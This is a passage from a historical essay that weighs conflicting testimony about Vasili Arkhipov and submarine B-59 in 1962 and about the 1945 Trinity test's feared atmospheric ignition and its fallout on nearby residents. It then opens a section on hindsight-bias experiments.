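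Two more of B-59's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, contributed to a 2012 volume of participants' memoirs. Leonenko commanded the torpedo department, and Mikhailov led a group of helmsmen in the navigation department. Most English-speaking readers know them through *Nuclear Folly* by the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy. A Belfer Center reviewer judged its treatment of the officers' deliberations the most detailed in English. The pacifist magazine Peace News summarises the sequence that Plokhy draws from the two men. While the submarine was submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, then changed his mind and surfaced. He climbed the conning tower with Arkhipov and a signals officer carrying a signalling lamp. An American Neptune patrol plane flew over with its searchlight on and, the Russians believed, fired tracer bullets close to the submarine. Savitsky hurried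 below and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied again, aimed at the destroyer *Cony*.

In Leonenko's telling, the signals officer then tried to follow the captain down and got stuck with his lamp. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw a light flashing from the *Cony*. The destroyer's captain, William Morgan, had told his signalman, Gary Slaughter, to apologise for the plane's behaviour. Arkhipov shouted down to Savitsky to stop the preparations, and the submarine acknowledged the apology.

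The last account comes from Ryurik Ketov. He commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, so he must have heard the story from someone else. In July 2012 he told Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive's specialist on Russia, that Savitsky thought the war had begun, panicked on the bridge, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. In his account, the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

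| Account | Date | What the witness could see | Where the crisis happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders' draft report | December 1962 | The probable author, Arkhipov, was aboard | No crisis | Nothing to end |
| Arkhipov | October 1997 | On the bridge with Savitsky | Surface | The glare stops Savitsky giving orders until he sees that the plane is firing past |
| Orlov | 1995 and 2002 | Aboard, but not on the bridge | Under water | Savitsky masters his anger and consults two officers |
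| Leonenko and Mikhailov | 2012 | Aboard, but did not see the exchange on the bridge | Under water, then on the surface | Savitsky changes his mind; later Arkhipov sees the American apology |
| Ketov | July 2012 | On another submarine | Surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |

The two versions that include the signals officer differ on whether the crew began to act on Savitsky's order. In Leonenko's, Savitsky gets below and they do, while in Ketov's the obstruction keeps him on the tower and no one acts on the order. Leonenko was the torpedo officer and should have known whether anyone had told his men to prepare a tube, so his account deserves more weight on this point than Ketov's.

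The American destroyers' logs confirm the practice charges, the surfacing on the evening of 27 October and the aircraft runs with bright lights. The *Cony*'s log also records an exchange by lamp in which B-59 answered "what ship?" with "Ship X". The reported gunfire is more doubtful. Drent dismisses it because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns, but that does not rule out gunfire from a Neptune. Slaughter remembered blinding flashes over the submarine from incendiary devices that the Neptune dropped to trigger its cameras. Men who had just come up from the dark could easily have taken these flashes for cannon fire. If they did, Arkhipov's figure of more than 300 shells shows how precise a mistaken memory can be.

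No American could hear what Savitsky said, so the only evidence for his order is Soviet recollections. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), a Russian history sympathetic to the crews, calls the participants' recollections one-sided because they wrote without documents and without regard to what the Americans were actually doing. Some veterans also had an openly patriotic purpose. Aleksei Dubivko, who commanded B-36, wrote in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that many of his comrades wanted accounts of the voyage to provide examples of courage and heroism.

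The 2012 memoirs appeared ten years after the Havana conference made B-59 famous, and that fame may have influenced them. But it does not easily explain why they include the signals officer in the hatch or move the scene to the surface, because the famous version had neither. Leonenko and Ketov agree with Arkhipov's speech about the setting. The simplest way to reconcile the witnesses is to suppose that Savitsky lost his temper under water and became frightened on the surface, perhaps calling for the torpedo both times. If so, the retellings put Arkhipov's intervention at the wrong moment. They have him overrule the captain under water, where Orlov describes only a consultation, and leave out the scene on the bridge in which two witnesses say he stepped in.

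### Who could authorise the torpedo

The familiar story also depends on the rule that three officers had to agree, which Stamper's *Vasili Arkhipov* (2022) repeats. The National Interest's *The Cuban Missile Crisis (Thanks to 1 Submarine)* (2018) adds that two approvals would normally have been enough, that a third was needed only because Arkhipov happened to be on board, and that Maslennikov concurred with the order. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus* (2022) attributes the requirement to Soviet Navy regulations.

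Neither Orlov's published recollections nor Arkhipov's speech contains such a rule, and Orlov doesn't report that Maslennikov wanted to fire. The best support for the rule is Orlov's remark that Savitsky consulted the two men, which a storyteller could easily retell as a vote. But a captain might consult his senior officers about surfacing in front of an enemy fleet even if no regulation required it.

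The Soviet Navy's actual requirements are hard to establish because no one has published the submarines' full orders, and Drent found that Mozgovoi and Huchthausen disagreed about them. According to Mozgovoi, the Main Naval Staff could authorise conventional weapons, but only a special order from the Minister of Defence could release the nuclear torpedo. In Huchthausen's book, an admiral tells the captains to use it if the Americans attack them under water or force them to the surface. Drent thinks this version is less credible, partly because the dialogue is imagined. Later in the same book, one of the captains opens his secret orders and finds the same rule that Mozgovoi describes.

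An incident on a third submarine, B-130, supports Mozgovoi's account. Burr and Blanton, citing Huchthausen's book, write that its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges. The officer responsible for the warhead told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov later said he had only wanted to impress the political officer and had never meant to fire, "because we would go up with it if we did".

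There is also evidence for looser rules. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Both reports could be true, since an admiral on the quayside could have told the captains something different from a strict written order. Even the oral instructions would not have covered Savitsky, because nobody had holed B-59. He could have claimed the authority to fire only under Huchthausen's wording or the version in the memoir of the former US defence secretary William Perry. In Perry's version, which TheBlaze's *Memoir describes harrowing moment Soviet submarine readied strike against U.S* (2016) summarises, Moscow had authorised the commanders to fire without asking again because communications were so poor.

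Moscow was anxious about nuclear weapons that day. *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), sent at 16:30 on 27 October, forbade the commander of Soviet forces in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. It listed missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft but not torpedoes, and the submarines answered to the naval staff, not to the commander in Cuba, so it does not show what Savitsky's orders were.

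Even if no rule gave Arkhipov a veto, he could still have swayed the captain, Savitsky. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, a respected officer of the same rank as Savitsky. The brigade had its own commander, who sailed with the group and spread his staff officers among the four boats, though several retellings wrongly give Arkhipov command of the whole flotilla. As a senior colleague, Arkhipov could offer advice that the captain was free to accept or reject. The outcome therefore also depended on Savitsky, who took the advice while exhausted and believing that his crew might be about to die.

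Retellings that count three votes also leave out the officer who looked after the nuclear torpedo. Each submarine had such an officer, and in Orlov's account Savitsky had to summon the one on B-59 before anything could happen. His counterpart on B-130 objected. Nobody has recorded what the B-59 officer said or would have done. He might have obeyed, but he might also have stopped a launch ordered in anger, so anyone who calls Arkhipov the decisive person has to explain why this officer would have failed to stop it.

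### How much danger there was

Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, argued from interviews and new Russian publications that the danger was grave. She concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using tactical nuclear weapons more than once, and that the American forces chasing them had no idea of the threat. Her argument rests on the whole situation rather than one man's temper. Tired captains, each with a nuclear weapon and cut off from Moscow, faced pursuers who were trying to make them uncomfortable. The Star-Advertiser quotes her as saying that the US Navy would probably have answered a launch with nuclear depth charges, starting "a chain of inadvertent developments" that could have ended in catastrophe.

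Burr and Blanton report that American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board, and they expected any Soviet use of nuclear weapons, deliberate or accidental, to bring a nuclear reply. They were less worried about the Soviet commanders, whom they called highly disciplined and unlikely to use nuclear weapons deliberately, and they reported that the other captains did not believe Savitsky had given the order. Orlov, whose story made Arkhipov famous, told them that he feared an accident more than an unauthorised launch, because exhausted men were handling failing machines. If he was right, Arkhipov's calm protected B-59 against only part of the danger, because it could not have stopped a faulty torpedo tube from firing.

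Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, found many contradictions among nine published accounts of the confrontation. He concluded that nobody on either side deserves the title of the man who saved the world, and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending either. The contradictions are good reason to accept the first conclusion, because if witnesses cannot agree on whether the crisis took place under water or on the surface, or whether the captain's order reached anyone, there is no firm event to credit to one man.

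Contradictory testimony is weaker support for his rejection of luck, which also needs evidence that restraint was built into the situation. Some evidence of that exists. Morgan chose to apologise, the Americans had orders not to attack, and on the stricter reading of the rules Savitsky had no authority to fire. Drent, twenty years earlier, also credited prudent officers on both sides. But if Leonenko is right, the apology worked because Arkhipov happened to be on the bridge to see it, and he was there because a man with a lamp had got stuck. Good discipline made it likely that someone would signal, but whether anyone on B-59 saw the signal in time depended partly on chance.

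Voorhees had already argued in a book, *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, that neither the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nor President Kennedy had any intention of starting a nuclear war. Their intentions would have affected how the two governments responded to an explosion at sea, but they have little bearing on what a captain who could not hear from his government would have done.

Sergey Radchenko, the historian who also doubts the evidence about Petrov, made a more basic objection to Meduza, that all the evidence for Arkhipov's intervention is oral history. He had hoped that the files on the crisis that the Russian Defence Ministry released in 2022 would shed light on it, but they contained nothing about it. He added that this proves nothing in itself, since a report from the submarine may still be in a closed archive. The same caution applies to the draft of December 1962.

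He is a little too dismissive when he speaks of "a piece of oral history", because by then at least three men from B-59, including the torpedo officer, had said that Savitsky called for the torpedo. Their agreement makes it more likely than not that Savitsky gave the order. It doesn't do the same for Arkhipov's refusal, because none of the three describes it in the form that made him famous. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko endorsed another historian's judgement that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

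People who accept much the same evidence can reach very different conclusions, as a worked example with invented figures shows. Suppose that Savitsky has called for the torpedo, and that five things must then happen in sequence before the world is at war.

1. Savitsky doesn't take the order back, and it reaches the torpedo crew.
2. The officer responsible for the warhead arms it, and the crew fire.
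3. The torpedo runs properly and explodes near the American ships.
4. The US Navy replies with nuclear weapons.
5. The fighting at sea grows into a general nuclear war.

If a pessimist gives each of the five steps a chance of 0.8, given the steps before it, the chance of general war is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If an optimist gives each step a chance of 0.3, it is about 0.24%. The pessimist's estimate for each step is less than three times the optimist's, but the resulting chance of war is about 135 times as large. One strong safeguard can also greatly reduce the total. If four steps have a chance of 0.8 and one has a chance of 0.1, the chance of war falls from 33% to about 4%.

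Someone who thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right about the whole chain should average their final answers, which gives about 16.5%. Using the midpoint of 0.55 at each step gives about 5%, which is too low for this kind of doubt. Nearly all of the 16.5% comes from the pessimistic view. So a historian can think that war was probably a remote prospect that evening and still hold that the risk, on the evidence available, was far too high.

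The rival arguments also concern different steps. The testimony of Orlov and Leonenko concerns the first, and the warhead officer's objection on B-130 concerns the second. The strongest evidence from Savranskaya and the Archive is the nuclear depth charges aboard the carriers, which concerns the fourth. Voorhees's claim about Khrushchev and Kennedy concerns the fifth, where a leader who wanted peace might still have stopped the war after ships had been sunk. Arkhipov was involved only in the first step, so saying that he saved the world means claiming that every later step would have gone wrong.

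### From Havana to the award

In October 2002 the National Security Archive held a conference in Havana for the fortieth anniversary of the crisis, and Orlov came to speak. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, drew the lesson that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". His remark was much easier to repeat than the more cautious introduction he and William Burr had published by the end of that month, which called Orlov's description of the order controversial and warned that an accident was the greater danger.

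In October 2012, for the fiftieth anniversary, the American broadcaster PBS showed a documentary called *The Man Who Saved the World*, a title the feature film about Petrov also used two years later. The documentary dramatized the scene on B-59, and the Archive quoted a newspaper critic who called it "overheated". Krulwich's article followed in 2016. A year later the Future of Life Institute gave Arkhipov's family its award, which required a person who had prevented a nuclear attack, as Blanton had said Arkhipov did. By 2022 the Archive was complaining that the episode had inspired "many sensationalist accounts", although the most memorable line in them came from Blanton, its own director.

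Later retellings embellished the story. Orlov described an order to make the torpedo ready, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *To the Brink of Armageddon* describes a torpedo already loaded in its tube and armed to fire. The article also says the crew surfaced to find a jazz band playing on a destroyer's deck, a scene Drent found in both books of recollections but not in the *Cony*'s log. Ethics Alarms claims that the incident was the basis for the 1995 submarine film *Crimson Tide*, but Arkhipov dated the first public account of the voyage to the middle of that year, too late for any screenwriter to have used it.

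Radchenko suggests why scholars have done little to stop this. The public wants certainty and drama, he writes, and careful study of the evidence tends to produce vague conclusions. Historians also feel it is responsible to stress how close the world came to nuclear war, since no one will later blame them for failing to warn. The same motive could affect anyone who tells the story to make people careful with a dangerous technology.

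Some writers have revised their accounts. Tara Ross now explains that B-59 surfaced because its batteries were running low, not because Arkhipov talked the captain into it, and that the supposed tracer fire was an aircraft dropping flares. Peace News ran the standard version in 2012, but returned to it in 2021 after reading Plokhy and admitted that the story was more complicated than it had thought. It added the stuck signals officer and the apology by lamp. But it still gave the rule that three officers had to agree as something "we know", and when it corrected Arkhipov's position, it wrongly called him the overall commander of the four submarines.

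## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Trinity is the only one of the three stories with a calculation that readers can check. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller presented it in a secret report for the Los Alamos laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which historians usually call LA-602. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so historians depend on recollections, one letter and an official history for what the physicists thought beforehand.

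### The summer of 1942

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to judge whether a fission bomb would work. Serber (1992), his assistant there, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* that they soon considered the question settled and wanted to discuss something more interesting. Teller proposed a far stronger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. He also raised the possibility that a bomb able to ignite deuterium might ignite the air. Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did the calculations and found that the air couldn't ignite. Serber wrote that "it was a question only for a few hours".

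Oppenheimer took the danger more seriously, at least at first, and went to see Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), drawing on Compton's memoir, describes a train journey from Berkeley and a talk at a lakeside holiday home in Michigan, where the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure the atmosphere would not ignite. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, puts the journey a year later and starts it at Los Alamos. The earlier date fits better with a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), in which Bethe said that his calculations convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer once he was back from seeing Compton.

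Serber blamed the recurring questions about igniting the atmosphere on a phone call in which Oppenheimer mentioned the idea to Compton. Compton talked about it, and it got into a document that went to Washington. Every so often, somebody there noticed it and sent the question back down.

The participants and historians disagree about how long the worry lasted. *The Berkeley summer study*, a Los Alamos anniversary article, describes it as "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test". Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later campaigned against the bomb, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Enrico Fermi, the best experimental physicist among them, did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan printed, did not accept all of Ellsberg's argument but thought he had shown that nobody at the time could simply dismiss the idea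 as nonsense. Wellerstein suspected that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played it down. Serber published his figure of a few hours half a century after the event, so the same doubt applies to him.

### What it would take to burn the air

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so two of them fuse only if they collide at great speed. Heat makes nuclei move faster. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the combined nucleus usually breaks up at once into a heavy fragment and a light one, which fly off with energy that can heat the nuclei around them. If that heat makes enough other pairs fuse, the reaction spreads.

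Fusion could spread through the air only if it produced heat faster than radiation carried it away. Electrons in hot air give off X-rays whenever they swerve past a nucleus, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. A log fire likewise goes out when it loses heat faster than the burning wood supplies it.

People wrote to Bethe asking why the sun burns if a bomb cannot ignite air or water, and he answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 1946). The sun's radiation must pass through an enormous depth of hot gas to escape, so the centre stays hot and a very slow reaction is enough to sustain it. A bomb heats a small volume of air or water, which loses its heat to the surroundings almost at once. Bethe gave the temperature of the air around a bomb as about a million degrees, compared with some 20 million at the centre of a star. Even at the temperature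 of a star, he estimated, the most favourable reactions in water would fall short of replacing the lost heat by a factor of at least 10<sup>26</sup>.

### The report of 1946

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure, then asked whether the fire could still spread. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic case they assumed that any two that touched would fuse, ignoring the electrical repulsion. They gave every reaction the largest energy available, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which is released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. They assumed this energy would heat the other nuclei before any of it reached the electrons, and they left out several effects that would have cooled the air further. They also found that hydrogen from the steam of a hot ocean would not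 make things worse.

Their main result was a ratio they called the safety factor, the rate at which the air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion supplies it. If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. The ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air grew hotter. According to Wellerstein, its lowest value was only about 1.6, which the three physicists found a little uncomfortable.

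This happens at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, roughly 100,000 times hotter than Bethe's figure for air near a bomb. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air, because fragments would fly out of a small hot region before passing on their energy. The three men put the minimum at a sphere 57 metres in radius. By their figures, heating it would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

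A larger fire would not have been much better able to sustain itself either. In a larger hot region, radiation collides with electrons on its way out and on average gains energy from them, so a growing fire would lose energy faster. With this effect included, they wrote in the summary that a chain reaction in air was impossible.

Their last paragraphs are more guarded. They left open a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres, they added, might cause ground shock and radioactive contamination that would be catastrophic worldwide. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet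 on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the confident summary, whereas Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, quotes the ending and suspects that few people who tell the story have read that far. Both passages are genuine, but the summary covers the reactions the three men had calculated, while the reservation is mostly about anything they had not thought of.

### What existed before the test

Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) mistakenly dates LA-602 to six months before Trinity, which makes a later write-up look like a safety check completed before the test. The scientists probably did make such a check, but the evidence for it is thinner. Bethe said that Teller had assigned Konopinski to the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and another physicist wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question. Wellerstein has found references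 to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen it, and its supposed number is suspiciously close to that of Serber's *Primer*. He thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar to that in LA-602, but he is not sure it was the same.

According to the laboratory's official technical history, the possibility of igniting the atmosphere received "the most careful attention" early in the project. It reports that at 3 MeV, about a hundred times the temperature of burning deuterium, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The philosopher David Hawkins, who wrote the history, concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled out the catastrophe. But Ball dates the history to 1947, and Wellerstein reads the passage as essentially repeating LA-602, so the factor of 60 may not date from the war.

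The best contemporary evidence is a letter that Teller sent to Fermi on 31 October 1945. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and gained by making Trinity look riskier. Even so, Teller had worked on the question, and three months after the test he was saying that the earlier argument had been weaker.

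Wiescher and Langanke report that before Trinity, no one had any experimental data on how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Compton remembered that he and Oppenheimer had set a standard that called for further experiments, and the physicists had not met it when they exploded the bomb.

### Three in a million

The odds that people attach to Trinity come from Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would not have continued the project if calculation had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance of vaporising the earth. She then wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and so the work continued.

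The first of these sentences states a limit and the second a result. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, merged them in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, giving the scientists' estimate as a probability of slightly less than three in a million. Buck had already nearly merged them, so Dudley is not solely to blame. A later error produced the familiar "one in three million", which is a ninth of Buck's figure. None of these writers names a document in which a Manhattan Project physicist calculated any such figure.

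Buck may not have heard it from Compton in the form she gave. Ball noticed that many of her quotations repeat passages from Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe blamed Buck for a misunderstanding and said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Three in a million is a strange limit in any case. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never have lived. Someone might accept that in a war that was killing far more than 7,000 people a day, but Buck gives no sign that Compton had done this calculation. In her article, Compton also says it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with any limit above zero.

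Bethe replied to Dudley in the same journal that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Horgan asked him about the idea in 1991, he laughed and called it "such absolute nonsense". He said he had been completely certain at Trinity that the atmosphere would not ignite, and had worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, might fail.

Bethe's earlier writing is more careful. In March 1946, when the US Navy was preparing to explode bombs at sea, he called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken". He said that atomic bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that a detailed examination would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb. Even in the 1991 interview, he said his own first result had shown ignition to be "incredibly unlikely", and used "impossible" only for Konopinski's. His confidence may have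 grown because the evidence became stronger, or because he had spent decades answering people like Dudley.

The evidence against ignition grew after the test. In 1951 Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to rework the question from first principles, and Breit's group developed better methods but reached the same answer. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why, and the nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. After Dudley's article, the Livermore weapons laboratory redid the calculations by computer. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, by the laboratory's director (Batzel, 1975), reported that even with reaction rates set far above the measured ones, the burn from a hypothetical 375-megaton bomb stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.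 According to Wellerstein, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, found in 1979 that ignition would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and an ocean with twenty times its real share of deuterium.

### Bets, and a line in a film

Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the explosion would set the air on fire, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Everyone who describes the scene treats the offer as a joke. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) reports in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of the test, that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided that Fermi had calmed people's nerves. Even if Fermi had been serious, we couldn't infer the odds of ignition from the bets, because nobody could have collected on the end of the world.

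James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American war research, watched the test from the base camp. The flash lasted longer than he had expected, and his immediate reaction was that the atmosphere had caught fire, which his companions had been joking about minutes earlier. Conant was not a nuclear physicist, and his fright is not evidence that ignition was likely, but it does show that an intelligent man close to the project had not entirely dismissed the idea.

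In the film *Oppenheimer*, General Groves is told that the chance of ignition is "near zero". Wellerstein thinks the film fairly shows that the scientists did not expect ignition, and that a layman like Groves might find their wording unnerving. But important parts of the scene are invented. The film has Oppenheimer consult Albert Einstein, who had no part in the project, instead of Compton. "Near zero" also matches none of the positions on record. It is weaker than Bethe's "impossible" and much vaguer than Buck's three in a million, though it is quite close to the last page of LA-602.

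There is also a German version of the story. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a glowing star. Ball argues that the German physicists held back because they doubted they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and he rejects the conclusion that Hitler was more cautious than the Americans. Speer's question was also about runaway fission, not about igniting the atmosphere.

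### Whether a right answer was a safe one

The physicists were right. That doesn't settle whether they were entitled to go ahead, because a person can reach a true conclusion by an argument that might easily have been wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks that are very unlikely and very grave. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

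P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The scientists calculated the danger if their argument was sound. The total risk also includes the danger if they made a mistake, multiplied by the chance that they did. When a calculation gives an extremely small risk, nearly all the real risk may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a physicist in July 1945 is 99% sure the argument is sound, and puts the chance of ignition at one in a billion if it is and one in 10,000 if it isn't. The table applies the formula to these figures and shows what happens when one of them changes.

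| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Confidence in the argument | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million |
| More exact calculation | 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Independent check | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Other evidence of safety | 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in a billion |

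The total in the first row is a thousand times larger than the calculated risk. Making the calculation a thousand times more exact leaves the total unchanged, while having a second team check it and find no mistake cuts the total to a tenth. Bethe and his critics were discussing different questions. Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities, because physical laws determine whether air burns. But a physicist's confidence in his own argument is a matter of probability, and on the day before the test it could not reasonably have been 100%. The same formula would apply to the similar calculations that some writers now want AI companies to make.

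These physicists and later bomb designers made enough mistakes that being 99% sure of a new argument about unmeasured reactions would have been bold. Serber wrote that some of the 1942 estimates for the bomb came out within 10% of the final values by "pure luck", because "there was an even number of mistakes". A few years earlier, Oppenheimer's group had missed the reaction cycle that powers heavy stars, partly because experimenters had given them a wrong result on nitrogen, the main gas in the atmosphere. Later bomb designers made larger errors. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a contemporary account of the hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, gives an expected yield of four to six megatons and an actual yield of about fourteen.

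The last figure in the first row, the risk if the argument is unsound, does more to support the physicists' case. Most mistakes in a safety argument are harmless because the thing is safe for some other reason, and here there were two. The Trinity bomb could not heat the air to anywhere near the dangerous temperature, so the argument did not depend on the narrow factor of 1.6. Stars also contain the same elements as the air and have kept them hot for billions of years without consuming them in a flash. Bethe made this comparison in 1946 but called it supplementary, because ideas about the temperature inside stars were also theoretical.

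Konopinski and his colleagues also guarded against error by setting their inputs at or near the worst values they could imagine, instead of using best estimates. An error in one number would probably not have changed their conclusion, and only an effect they had missed could have overturned it. Bethe considered the most likely such effect, a resonance, which is an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He found that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

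This evidence suggests that the decision to test was much better founded than the legend of a gamble with the planet implies, at least if the wartime argument resembled the one written down in 1946. Percy Bridgman, another Nobel-winning physicist, was not persuaded by this kind of reasoning. In a letter that reached Groves before the naval tests of 1946, he found the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" to be "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he mainly feared a public reaction against science. Wellerstein wonders whether the letter prompted LA-602, the document on which the project scientists' reputation for care now rests.

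### The people downwind

The legend about igniting the atmosphere leaves out the people the test did endanger. The planners worried about safety, so they chose a dry, thinly populated site. In May 1945 they rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material, most of which rose high into the air. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a lethal or serious dose under "even the most extreme assumptions". In his opinion, nobody outside the area the project controlled would "in fact be measurably exposed".

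That second forecast proved wrong within hours. Carr has reconstructed the day from the monitors' records. The bomb was due to go off at four in the morning, but it was raining, and rain would have brought the radioactive dust down in a concentrated patch. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know whether the weapon worked, so the test could not be put off to another day. The team waited an hour and a half and fired at 5:29, in weather that the forecaster described as "possible but not ideal".

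Two days earlier, the project's doctors had set the evacuation threshold at 15 roentgens an hour. At half past eight one monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles north-east of the tower. Soon afterwards Joseph Hoffman, the only man with authority to order an evacuation, measured 15 himself, seven miles east of Bingham. He did not order one, because the monitors believed that nobody lived where the readings were high.

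A couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon, and the project discovered them only the day after the test. Two of the doctors visited and decided not to move them for now. It had rained on the evening of the test, and the doctors noted that the family might have been drinking contaminated water ever since. Louis Hempelmann, who ran radiation safety, estimated that the Ratliffs received 49.4 roentgens in six weeks. That was below the limit of 75 in two weeks that he and his colleagues had set, but an American nuclear worker today may receive only about 5 in a year. Decades later Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." Mr Ratliff said that the ground and the fence posts had looked frosted for days. His dogs developed raw, bleeding feet and sores on their backs, and in December the government bought 75 cattle from two ranches.

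How much illness the fallout caused is still unclear. In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute published six papers on the cancers that Trinity may have caused and concluded that the doses were too uncertain for a firm estimate. The evidence on infant deaths is more contentious. Kathleen Tucker and Robert Alvarez argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that infant deaths in New Mexico had risen after the test, and they suspected fallout. The timing fits, but statewide counts cannot separate the effect of fallout from other causes of infant death in the 1940s, such as summer infections. The monitoring does not help much, because the project had mailed its film badges to post offices, not to families. Comparing monthly deaths inside and outside the path of the cloud would be a better test, although so few people lived in the area that even a real effect might be hard to see.

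## Experiments on hindsight, outcomes and credit

Hempelmann, who had seen the radiation readings, attributed the outcome for Trinity's neighbours to luck. People who hear of a risky decision only after it has ended well often judge it differently, an effect psychologists have measured for fifty years. Their experiments concern surgery, a colonial war and an imaginary space vehicle, not nuclear alerts. They can suggest where to look for errors in a retelling, but only the historical record can show whether those errors exist.

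### Known endings look likely

In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his papers, Fischhoff wrote that an essay by the psychologist Paul Meehl had inspired his work on the subject and that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced it. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Petrov had the opposite problem, because the signal he received was clear but false.

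In the best known of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, students read about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. One group was not told how the war ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated, from the passage alone, how likely each ending had been. Students who had not been told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%.

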